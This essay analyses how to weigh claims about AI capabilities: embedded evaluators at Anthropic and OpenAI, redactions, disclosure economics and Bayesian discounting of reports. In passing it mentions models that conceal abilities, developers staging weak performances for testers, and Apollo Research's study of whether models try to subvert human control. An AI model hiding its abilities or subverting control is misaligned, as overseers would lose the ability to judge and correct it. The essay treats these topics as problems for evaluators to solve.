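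| Open weights | Public refutation, often within days | What that model can do | Strong for abilities it has |
| Securities filing | Lawsuits, investors' losses, possible prosecution | Specific facts about the present | Strong for facts, weaker for forecasts |
| Embedded evaluators | Contradiction by people who have seen internal evidence | Unreleased models and their limits | Potentially the strongest, depending on access |

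How much a demonstration proves depends on how it was run. The developer may have picked the task after many private failures, or people may be secretly helping the system, as prosecutors allege they were at the shopping app Nate. Both are much harder to do if an outsider picks the task on the day.

Publishing a model's weights is good evidence of its capability because outsiders can run the model and test it. The developer's sacrifice is not what makes publication convincing, since the developer with the best model gives up the most by letting everyone copy it. Outsiders learn nothing from these tests about a better model the developer has kept, or about a version it never published, such as the one behind Moonshot's higher hacking score.

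An American company that sells shares to the public may have to repay investors' losses if its registration document contains a materially false statement, even if it did not mean to mislead. This makes a filing much better evidence than an interview with one of the company's executives. But the penalty mainly deters overoptimism. A warning that never comes true rarely leads to a lawsuit, so lawyers tend to add warnings freely. Anthropic's statement in November that it had met its threshold for faster AI research was partly a forecast and partly a warning, so it is weaker evidence than a figure for past revenue in the same document would be.

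### Why limits are harder to show than abilities

A demonstration can prove that an AI system has an ability but not that it lacks one, because a strong system can imitate a weak one but not vice versa.

Suppose an audience thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer's model can break into well-defended computers. If the model does so in front of reliable witnesses, the audience's estimate rises to nearly 100%. If the developer invites everyone to watch the model fail, the estimate stays at 50%, because a developer with a capable model could stage the same failure by choosing weak prompts. The failure is informative only if someone else controls the test and wants the model to succeed.

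The weight a clean test result deserves depends on how good the testers are. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden ability. If the testers would find the ability 80% of the time when it is there, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 17%. If they would find it only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 41%. A clean report is therefore hard to interpret unless the testers also say how likely they were to catch a hidden ability. They could estimate this by practising on models deliberately trained to conceal one.

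A developer's resources and purchases can sometimes reveal its limits. A developer with very few chips can't have trained an enormous model, and one that pays a high price for a rival's model probably has nothing as good. Such evidence sets only a rough upper limit on its capability, because a better training method can produce a more capable model with the same chips.

### Evaluators inside the companies

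Embedded evaluators can test models the public never sees, which makes them the most promising source of evidence about AI's limits. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff roughly the access its employees have. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that there are six of these evaluators and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish all its evidence because some would help criminals and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators can see this evidence and publish their conclusions.

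OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Agreeing on the scope makes the assessments less reliable for checking limits, because a developer could exclude what it wants to hide.

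Critics doubt that such evaluators are independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. METR is also small, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

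Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate, but that rule doesn't address friendships between evaluators and the company's staff. Still, METR has publicly criticised the way Anthropic described its research speed-up in August, which an evaluator that only wanted to please its host would probably not have done. The criticism was mild, though, and publishing a much more damaging finding would be a harder test of METR's independence.

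Anthropic's power to end evaluators' access matters less than it seems, because using it would also send a signal. A developer that expelled its evaluators after a critical report would give people reason to assume the worst. The developer could do more harm quietly, by steering evaluators away from certain projects or giving them too little time. Evaluators could protect themselves by publishing what they asked to see and whether they saw it.

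Hosting evaluators may also reveal less about a developer's candor as more developers do it. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. If they all do, hosting evaluators will no longer distinguish a candid developer from the rest, and readers will have to rely on what the evaluators find.

### Limits on use instead of limits on ability

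Since a government can't prove that its AI lacks a dangerous ability, it might try to show that it wouldn't use one. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could reassure rivals who might otherwise attack it before powerful AI enables it to threaten their survival.

A costly signal may fail to reassure a rival because the penalty for breaking a promise is too small. If the United States would lose 20 by breaking a promise but could gain 100, an aggressive government could make the promise, wait until it was dominant and then break it. American voters might not even punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. Intentions also change. A rival may believe the current president and still worry about the next one, or about how having great power would change either.

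Patell and Guest therefore also consider *foreclosure guarantees*, actions that would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to attack its rivals in this way. One option they discuss is hardware that would prevent AI systems from having certain capabilities. This would come closest to proving a limit on ability, but a rival would have to inspect the hardware to believe the limit was real, and inspection revives the fear of espionage that has blocked many arms agreements.

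The task is easier if the rival is unsure about the danger. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that AI could make any country dominant, a 50% chance that the United States would then get there first, and a 50% chance that it would use its dominance against the rival. The combined chance of disaster is 12.5%. If the rival would go to war only above 10%, lowering the last figure to 35% would prevent war by reducing the total to 8.75%. Patell and Guest think restraint becomes more feasible under realistic uncertainty, though they don't claim it is the best option.

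Companies can unintentionally undermine these signals. Patell and Guest quote research finding that, after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A company that boasts to investors about overwhelming superiority may therefore undo some of its government's reassurance.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

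On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the delay is at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said no safety or security incident prompted the decision.

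Readers could take the delay as evidence about Anthropic's strength or its caution, but it is poor evidence of strength. They might infer that the next model will be powerful enough to need special protection, or that Anthropic can wait because it is ahead. But a developer loses more by delaying an excellent model than a mediocre one, much as it loses more by releasing an excellent model's weights, and a developer whose next model was going to disappoint might be glad of a respectable reason to wait.

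Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence of caution, since a company that cared only about speed would be less willing to wait. How much better depends on how far the delay set the company back. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. Other research continues during the delay, so Anthropic loses much less than six weeks of progress.

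Both can be right, because Anthropic could lose sales and its place in a close race by delaying six weeks while hardly changing when anyone builds dangerous AI. The strength of the signal depends on the lost sales, but the two or three days better indicate how much safer the delay makes anyone else. Lifland's group favours a much longer slowdown, so it might be inclined to call this one small, but it was more generous about another of Anthropic's measures.

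That measure is a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses any new frontier model to help build its successors. If the company kept to this throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, Lifland expects a median delay of about two weeks to the full automation of AI research and about four weeks to the automation of nearly all office work. Amodei had recommended that the law require 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to keep up. Comparing 14 days with 60 gives a rough indication of how much delay Anthropic is willing to accept when its rivals don't have to wait.

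The bigger objection is that outsiders can't see the cost. They don't know Anthropic's training schedule, and one commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Anthropic's other evidence is also hard to check. It says it used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues, but outsiders can't judge what that achieved without knowing how serious the issues were. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost to itself, but adds that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious.

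Some of what Anthropic gave up would be hard to fake. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that make its models more capable to work such as alignment. All of them would know if the move was a sham. If each of 100 people independently had a 1% chance of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63%. Anthropic had also just become a public company, so shareholders could sue over a false statement about its next product. But staff could confirm that they had been reassigned without knowing whether the training run would otherwise have started in November.

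METR's evaluators may be able to find out whether Anthropic held the run back. In the September essay that Gyges criticises, Amodei called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". If METR reported that the run had been ready to start in November and that Anthropic delayed it, that would be much better evidence than the announcement.

Anthropic's shares were up about 8% on the morning of the announcement, according to The Straits Times. The shares had been volatile since their debut, so one morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors did not treat the delay as a disaster. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if security and safety have not improved enough by January. If a rival has released a stronger model by then, Anthropic will lose much more by waiting longer, so the extension will be harder to dismiss as a gesture.

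## What silence and redaction reveal

Evaluators inside a company can help outsiders judge its claims only if the company lets them publish what they find. Before METR published its assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers have to decide whether such a gap is a bad sign, a good sign or neither. Economists first studied this problem in markets where sellers know more about their goods than buyers do.

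### Why the best should speak first

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate papers, that a seller's silence can reveal what the seller is hiding. Their argument, now known as *unravelling*, assumes that buyers can verify whatever a seller discloses, so a seller can withhold information but can't lie.

Suppose each developer's model has a capability between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and customers pay what they think the model is worth. Developers can prove their model's capability for free. If nobody does, customers pay the average, 50. Every developer above 50 then publishes its proof because it would earn more by doing so. Customers now know that the silent developers are below 50 and pay them only 25. Everyone above 25 then publishes, the price of a silent developer's model falls to 12.5, and so on until everyone above 0 has published.

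If AI worked like this, a customer could assume the worst about any result that a developer withheld. But proving a result usually costs money, and in 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to the argument. The cost might be an auditor's fee, or the sales a developer loses when rivals learn something useful. If it is 10, a developer with a value of 20 gets 20 − 10 = 10 by publishing. The average value of all developers below 20 is also 10, so it does equally well by staying silent.

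| Cost of disclosure | Who stays silent | Average capability of the silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only a developer at 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Everyone below 20 | 10 |
| 30 | Everyone below 60 | 30 |
| 50 or more | Everyone | 50 |

Silence is therefore strong evidence of bad news only when disclosure would do the developer little harm. Zhu, in slides on Verrecchia's paper, suggests that this harm may shrink over time, which could explain why companies report some figures late. A training method that would help rivals today might be common knowledge in a year, and a developer that still wouldn't discuss it then would need a different justification. Zhu also mentions that a manager may delay bad news until there is good news to offset it.

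Ronald Dye found another limit in 1985, which is that the audience may not know whether the speaker has any evidence to disclose. Suppose disclosure is free again, but only 75% of developers have tested their models, and the others can't prove that they haven't. Developers with results below 33 then stay silent. Half of the silent developers are hiding a poor result and half have nothing to report, so customers can't assume the worst.

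If 99% of developers had run the test, only those scoring below 9 would hide their results. A law that required every developer to run a test would therefore make silence more revealing, even if it didn't require anyone to publish the score.

### When the strongest keep quiet

All of this assumes that the audience rewards high capability. If the audience punishes it, as a regulator might, the weakest developers should speak first. Those below 50 would prove how weak they are, those who stayed silent would then average 75, and the process would continue until silence marked a developer as the strongest. But a developer can't easily prove that its model lacks an ability, so this reverse unravelling may never start.

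Most developers face both kinds of audience. Suppose customers pay for capability as before and proof is free, but anyone who proves a capability above 80 loses 60 to new restrictions or to rivals who copy its methods. Developers between 43 and 80 then publish. Those below 43 have little to show and those above 80 would lose too much, so both groups stay silent. Almost a third of the silent developers are in the strongest fifth of all developers.

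The meaning of silence therefore depends on the ability in question. Developers have every reason to publish high programming scores, so an unpublished score is probably mediocre. A developer that publishes nothing about biological weapons may have a harmless model, a dangerous one or no test results. A government's refusal of inspections is just as hard to interpret, since a state may refuse whether or not it is armed.

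### How much developers disclose

Developers have become less open about how they build their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclosed about matters such as training data, risks and effects on society. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The comparison is rough because the 2025 edition changed some questions and added developers.

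IBM scored 95 for transparency, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, those two companies shared nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they do to reduce them. The leading developers scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little to gain from a high one.

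Simple unravelling would not predict this order, since IBM's models are not among the most capable. Disclosure costs explain it better. A developer with a leading model has more to lose if rivals learn how it was trained, while some customers insist on knowing. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing what went into their models. Because the group is so small, one company as open as IBM could account for much of the difference. Stanford HAI attributes the scores mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, not to industry-wide incentives.

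Seven developers, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted their own reports for Stanford CRFM's transparency index. *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, whose reports the researchers had to prepare themselves. A developer can be silent towards the public and still show a great deal to an evaluator it trusts. Less than a year later, Anthropic gave METR access to internal data that METR called "unprecedented", so its failure to submit a report is poor evidence that it had an unusually weak model or unusual secrets.

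### What Anthropic removed

The conditions of that access let Anthropic redact any non-public information from the published assessment without METR's consent. METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

METR used that right. It said that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in reaching them. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing their contents. Bot Mutiny summarises the table in which METR listed what it had seen but could not discuss: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to prevent confidential details from helping its competitors move faster.

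Without the right to comment on redactions, METR could not have told readers whether a missing passage held a trivial detail or the main reason for a conclusion. The right also makes METR's other reports more useful. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions, except where noted. That statement is more credible now that METR has shown it will tell readers when a redaction does remove something important.

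METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could jeopardise its future access to companies, so it had some reason to soften its complaints. Brinsa reports that it nonetheless told readers they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

### What a reader can still infer

Readers cannot tell from Anthropic's reason for the redactions whether the hidden evidence pointed to faster or slower progress. A rival would benefit from learning about a method that works, and would save time by learning that a promising method had failed.

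The redacted evidence probably didn't settle how fast Anthropic is progressing. METR had seen all of it and still would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times, a range about as wide as the one it got from benchmark scores alone. METR also wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it was allowed to publish only part of its case, and that the full case is stronger. He could also be right, because the redacted evidence may have made METR surer that the speed-up was real, or that AI had caused it, without showing exactly how large it was.

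According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders can roughly check the headline figure against the scores of released models, but they have little except METR's word for the claim about bottlenecks, which matters more for forecasting.

Some gaps in the assessment came from limits on what METR examined rather than from redactions. METR worked from records and interviews, and Brinsa notes that it neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. That alone is weak evidence that Anthropic had something to hide, but it shows that evaluators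 need more than a right to flag redactions. If a developer ends an inquiry early, there is no finding to redact, and readers learn of the gap only if the evaluator can describe what it was unable to study.

### Secrets from rivals and secrets from Parliament

On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. A week later White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused, writing that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers (White, 2026). White conceded that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess." Sam McCandlish had defended the redactions similarly in November.

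Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material but saw no reason why Anthropic could not show it to his committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December and added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne has the stronger argument, because Anthropic's stated reason applies much more to publication than to a confidential reading. In Verrecchia's terms, showing the report to a few legislators costs less than showing it to every rival, so refusing the legislators reveals more. If publishing would cost Anthropic 30 and a confidential copy would cost 5, then in the earlier example Anthropic would withhold the report from the public at any value below 60, but from the committee only at values below 10.

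The numbers can't be applied literally, because nobody knows whether Anthropic would gain or lose if legislators believed its research was speeding up. Anthropic could also answer that committees leak, and that if it agreed to one request, legislatures in other countries would make their own. A supervised reading with no copies would address the concern about leaks better than the concern about further requests. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, and suggests that the US Congress subpoena the company.

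### The terms OpenAI gave its assessors

OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors, announced in November 2026, also let the company keep evidence from being published, but on somewhat different terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the conditions for a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study of whether models try to subvert human control. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

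| Assessor | What the company may redact | What the assessor may say about it | Another limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether findings depended on it | Anthropic could decline requests for information |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | On request, intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
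| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | On request, confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | Nothing from talks with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

Of the terms in the table, only Apollo's expressly forbid redacting a finding because it is unfavourable. The rule may be hard to enforce, because an embarrassing result will often rest on confidential data, and OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion. It is still useful because it gives Apollo grounds to object.

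The rule about staff is more restrictive. If an engineer tells Apollo that a safety test was badly run, Apollo can't publish the remark unless it finds independent proof or OpenAI confirms it. But if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI then can't block a finding without readers learning that it blocked something. This restores some of the pressure to disclose that the unravelling argument describes.

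Transluce will also report which access it asked for and which requests OpenAI turned down. This addresses the kind of gap that Anthropic left when it dropped the check on computing power. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which sits above OpenAI's managers and will see what the public can't. The committee is independent of the managers, but it belongs to the organisation that oversees OpenAI, so it does not replace the outside scrutiny Byrne wants.

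Critics of OpenAI's programme have focused on access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers say the programme falls far short of what the company promised, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is at least as serious for anyone judging capability claims, because outsiders can test only released models for themselves. METR's assessment of Anthropic, despite its redactions, included scores for models that the public has never used.

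## How much to discount a report

Readers usually have to judge a capability claim before anyone can check it. They can start from what they believed before the claim and estimate how likely a speaker with a weaker system would have been to say the same thing. These estimates are rough, but writing them down as numbers shows which ones matter most.

### Claims that are true or false

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer's unreleased model can do a month of an engineer's work unaided, and the developer then announces that it can. To judge the announcement, the reader needs to guess how often a developer with such a model would make that claim, and how often a developer without one would.

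Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer has a certain model. The developer would announce the model 90% of the time if it had it, and 60% of the time if it didn't. Out of 100 such developers, 27 of the 30 that have the model would announce it, and so would 42 of the 70 that don't. Only 27 of the 69 announcements would be true, so an announcement should raise the reader's estimate only from 30% to 39%.

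The same calculation, known as Bayes' rule, works for other kinds of evidence:

| What the developer does | How often a capable developer would do it | How often an incapable one would | Belief afterwards, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announces the ability | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| Demonstrates it on tasks that outsiders choose | 80% | 5% | 87% |
| Denies having it | 50% | 90% | 19% |

Only the ratio of the two rates matters. The demonstration is convincing because a capable developer is 16 times as likely to manage it as an incapable one, even though one in five capable developers would not. The denial leaves some doubt because half of the capable developers would also deny having the capability, perhaps to avoid a regulator's attention. A statement that both kinds of developer would make equally often should not change anyone's mind.

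A developer's announcement that it has a brilliant model is weak evidence, because most developers without one would have announced the same thing. A common mistake is to consider only that a developer with such a model would surely announce it.

### Claims with a number

For a score or another quantity, the reader needs an estimate made before the report (the prior mean) and a guess at how far the speaker usually exaggerates (the expected bias). Each comes with a spread, or standard deviation, which is roughly how far off the guess is likely to be. The variance is the square of the spread. The formula is then:

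estimate = prior mean + weight × (report − expected bias − prior mean)

weight = variance of true capability ÷ (variance of true capability + variance of the bias)

Suppose the prior mean is 100 with a spread of 10, the developer reports 125, and the expected bias is 8. Subtracting the bias gives 117, which is 17 above the prior mean. If the bias has a spread of 5, the corrected report gets a weight of 100 ÷ (100 + 25) = 0.8 and the estimate is 113.6. If the bias has a spread of 20, the weight is 100 ÷ (100 + 400) = 0.2 and the estimate is 103.4. The expected bias is the same in both cases, but in the second the report moves the estimate by only 3.4 because the reader is less certain how large the bias is.

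Honest measurement error also lowers the weight, because its variance adds to the variance of the bias. This error can be very large for the newest models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of software tasks that take a person 12 hours. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few tasks that long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities are getting harder to measure.

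Trends can be more reliable than levels. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human completion times could make METR's horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A constant error cancels out of the growth rate, as with equal cheating in Soviet statistics.

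The formula fails for extreme claims. If the developer in the first example reported 200, the formula would put its model at 173.6, more than seven spreads above the prior mean. A sensible reader would instead conclude that the developer was exaggerating in a way the expected bias did not cover.

### Why a known bias does little harm

The formula comes from accounting research on company managers who want to influence their share price. *Module 4* (Jiang, 2025) works through the simplest version for students, in which investors know exactly how much the manager gains from a higher price. They can then subtract the exaggeration and learn the truth, as in Kartik's model of lying costs.

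In 2000 Paul Fischer and Robert Verrecchia dropped the assumption that investors know how much the manager wants a high price. In their model, the manager may even want a low one, for instance just before receiving options to buy shares at the current price. Investors can still subtract the average bias, but they learn less from the report because they can't tell whether a high one comes from a good company or an unusually eager manager.

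*Reporting Bias* (Nguyen, 2015) sets out the solution, in which the manager's exaggeration equals the weight investors give the report, times how much the manager wants a high price, divided by the cost of lying. Distrust therefore limits exaggeration, since a manager gains little by misleading investors who give the report little weight. In the example above, with the cost of lying set at 1, the spread of the bias rises from 5 to 20 only if uncertainty about the manager's motives grows sixteenfold, from 6.25 to 100.

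The model implies that a speaker's reports become more informative when the audience learns what the speaker stands to gain, even if the speaker keeps exaggerating. Jiang cites supporting evidence from 2006, when new US rules made companies disclose more about executives' pay and investors began to respond more strongly to earnings reports. An AI developer could likewise disclose which contracts, share sales or safety rules depend on a reported result.

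Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues estimate in *How uncertain is the market about managers’ reporting objectives?* that investors are generally only slightly uncertain about company managers' motives, and that managers exaggerate earnings on average by at most about a quarter of a percent of a company's assets. They suggest this is because companies must disclose managers' pay and share dealings, and managers risk being sued. But they find more uncertainty about managers' motives at fast-growing companies. AI developers are growing very fast, often address investors and regulators in the same statement, and make most of their capability claims outside audited accounts. The bias in those claims is probably much harder to predict than the bias in earnings.

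### Estimating the bias

The first thing to find out is who the speaker most needed to persuade at the time, because that usually determines whether to expect overstatement or understatement. It is harder to judge how far the claim is from the truth.

A *statement against interest*, one that would hurt the speaker if people believed it, needs little or no discount. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a model failed an important test. Suppose also that the developer would admit a failure only 30% of the time, but would claim a failure just 1% of the time if the model had passed. An admission then raises the reader's estimate to 93%, even though developers would hide 70% of failures.

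Whether a statement is against the speaker's interest depends on who is listening. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. An investor can take these modest internal figures as an admission against the companies' interest. A regulator who fears that AI will soon automate AI research should be more careful, because the companies may want to reassure regulators and low figures help them do so.

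Past accuracy is the most direct evidence of how much to discount a report. Epoch AI tested leading models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that most developers' published scores on GPQA, a science test, closely matched its own results. The expected bias in that kind of claim is therefore near zero, and a reader who routinely subtracted ten points would usually have been wrong.

A developer's choice of tests can flatter its model even when the scores are accurate. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score for its V4 model. But the model compared less well with American ones on benchmarks that DeepSeek had left out of its report. The report's overall impression therefore deserved a larger discount than the GPQA score, which deserved little.

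Some bias is unintentional. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that computers can search it. It compared each published score with the scores the same model got from a range of plausible instructions, and most published scores were above the median of those scores. The developers may simply have reported the score from whichever instruction had worked best during development. A reader should therefore expect a small upward bias even from people who seem honest.

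Sources with opposed interests are especially useful when they agree. CAISI belongs to a government that would like Chinese models to be behind, so its confirmation of DeepSeek's score is stronger evidence than a Chinese laboratory's would be. CAISI (2026) judged that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. Its developer, Z.ai, which was planning to sell shares in Shanghai, had said much the same about the model's coding. CAISI also concluded that GLM-5.2 was only about as capable as GPT-5.2, an American model from December 2025. That may well be right, but it suits the US government, so a reader should want a second source.

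When opposed sources disagree, the truth may lie outside the range of their estimates. During the missile gap, even the lowest American forecast of August 1960 put the number of Soviet missiles more than ten times too high.

### When five reports count as one

Several reports of the same thing can be worth no more than one. Suppose five executives each announce that AI will soon do a certain job. If all five gain from the same belief and would say the same thing as one another whatever the truth, the first announcement should raise a reader's belief from 30% to 39%, at the rates in the first example, and the other four should add nothing. A reader who counted each announcement separately would end up at 76%.

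In most cases, speakers' biases are partly shared and partly independent. If a share ρ of the variance in those biases comes from a common stake, n reports are worth n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. When ρ is 0.8, five reports are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above 1.25, because averaging cancels out the speakers' individual biases but not the bias they share.

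A score that appears in a dozen reports may also come from a single measurement. *The novelty exposed* (2026) looked at 40 technical reports on open-weight language models. In 22 of them, the developers took some or all of the scores for competing models from other people's reports, and only eight included any evaluation by a third party. Readers should trace a repeated score to its source before treating each report as separate evidence.

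### The danger of discounting too much

A reader who halved every AI company's claims because of bomber gaps and selectively chosen benchmarks would have discounted them too much in the recent past. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, and the public both expected far too little progress. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. A reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

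| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Task length at 80% success (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
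| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026 |

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted the progress in mathematics in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, called the forecast "pure fantasy". Anyone who dismissed Schmidt because of his ties to the industry would have rejected one of the few good forecasts.

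Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so he had some incentive to find the sceptics wrong. But his conclusion matches an older record that he didn't compile. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes contests from 2021 to 2023 in which superforecasters underestimated benchmark progress by the widest margins. Machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters' had not. Cotra forecast in January 2026 that the longest task length at 50% success would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this was much too low.

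AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the opposite impression, with only one of five settled forecasts correct. The misses include Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. But five forecasts chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, and the ledger grades by deadline, so a prediction that comes true a month late counts the same as one that never does. Knowing how late a prediction runs is more useful for planning. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) measured how far reality lagged behind their own scenario of very fast progress. They first found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and in July raised this to about 75%. At 75% of the predicted pace, progress they expected in 12 months would take 16.

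The discount should also depend on the kind of claim. Todd's most dramatic examples are benchmarks, mathematics and revenue. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or the size of the economy. Naam's comparison also suggests that benchmark results are still a poor guide to how well AI does long, messy work. The record supports a small discount for a company leader's forecast of a test score and a larger one for a forecast that AI will replace a profession. We can't infer from eighteen months of unusually fast progress that company leaders will be nearly right next time.

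### Belief and precaution

Overrating a rival and underrating it rarely do equal harm. That difference should affect a government's actions but not its estimate of the rival's abilities. Suppose a precaution costs 5 and would prevent a loss of 100 if the rival has some ability. It is worth taking whenever the chance of that exceeds 5%, so a government should take it at an estimate of 39%, and still take it if the rival's denial lowers the estimate to 19%. Sabotaging the rival's project might prevent the same loss at a cost of 60, which would make sense only if the chance exceeded 60%.

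If analysts who believe the figure is 39% report 70% "to be safe", the precaution goes ahead as before, but so does the sabotage. Padding an estimate is safe only if overestimating is the less harmful error in every decision that uses it, and the analysts usually don't know who will use it. A padded estimate could also lead the government's own laboratories to cut safety work, as in the race models. If three offices in turn each raise a forecast by 20%, the last reader gets a number 73% too high and has no way to tell.

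### One announcement from start to finish

A rival state's science ministry might announce an unreleased model that it says scores 160 on a capability index and can break into well-defended networks without human help. Another government's analysts would then have to assess these claims.

They start with their estimate from the day before. The rival's best released model scores 140 when outsiders test it, and its unreleased models have usually scored about four points higher. That gives a prior mean of 144, with a spread of 6.

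The ministry spoke a week before its legislature votes on money for computing, so the analysts expect overstatement. Outsiders have checked four of its earlier scores, which were too high by 2, 3, 5 and 10 points, or 5 on average. The standard deviation of those errors is 3.6. The analysts raise it to 6 because four cases are few and the ministry has never had so much money at stake. They don't add anything for measurement error, because the standard deviation already includes it.

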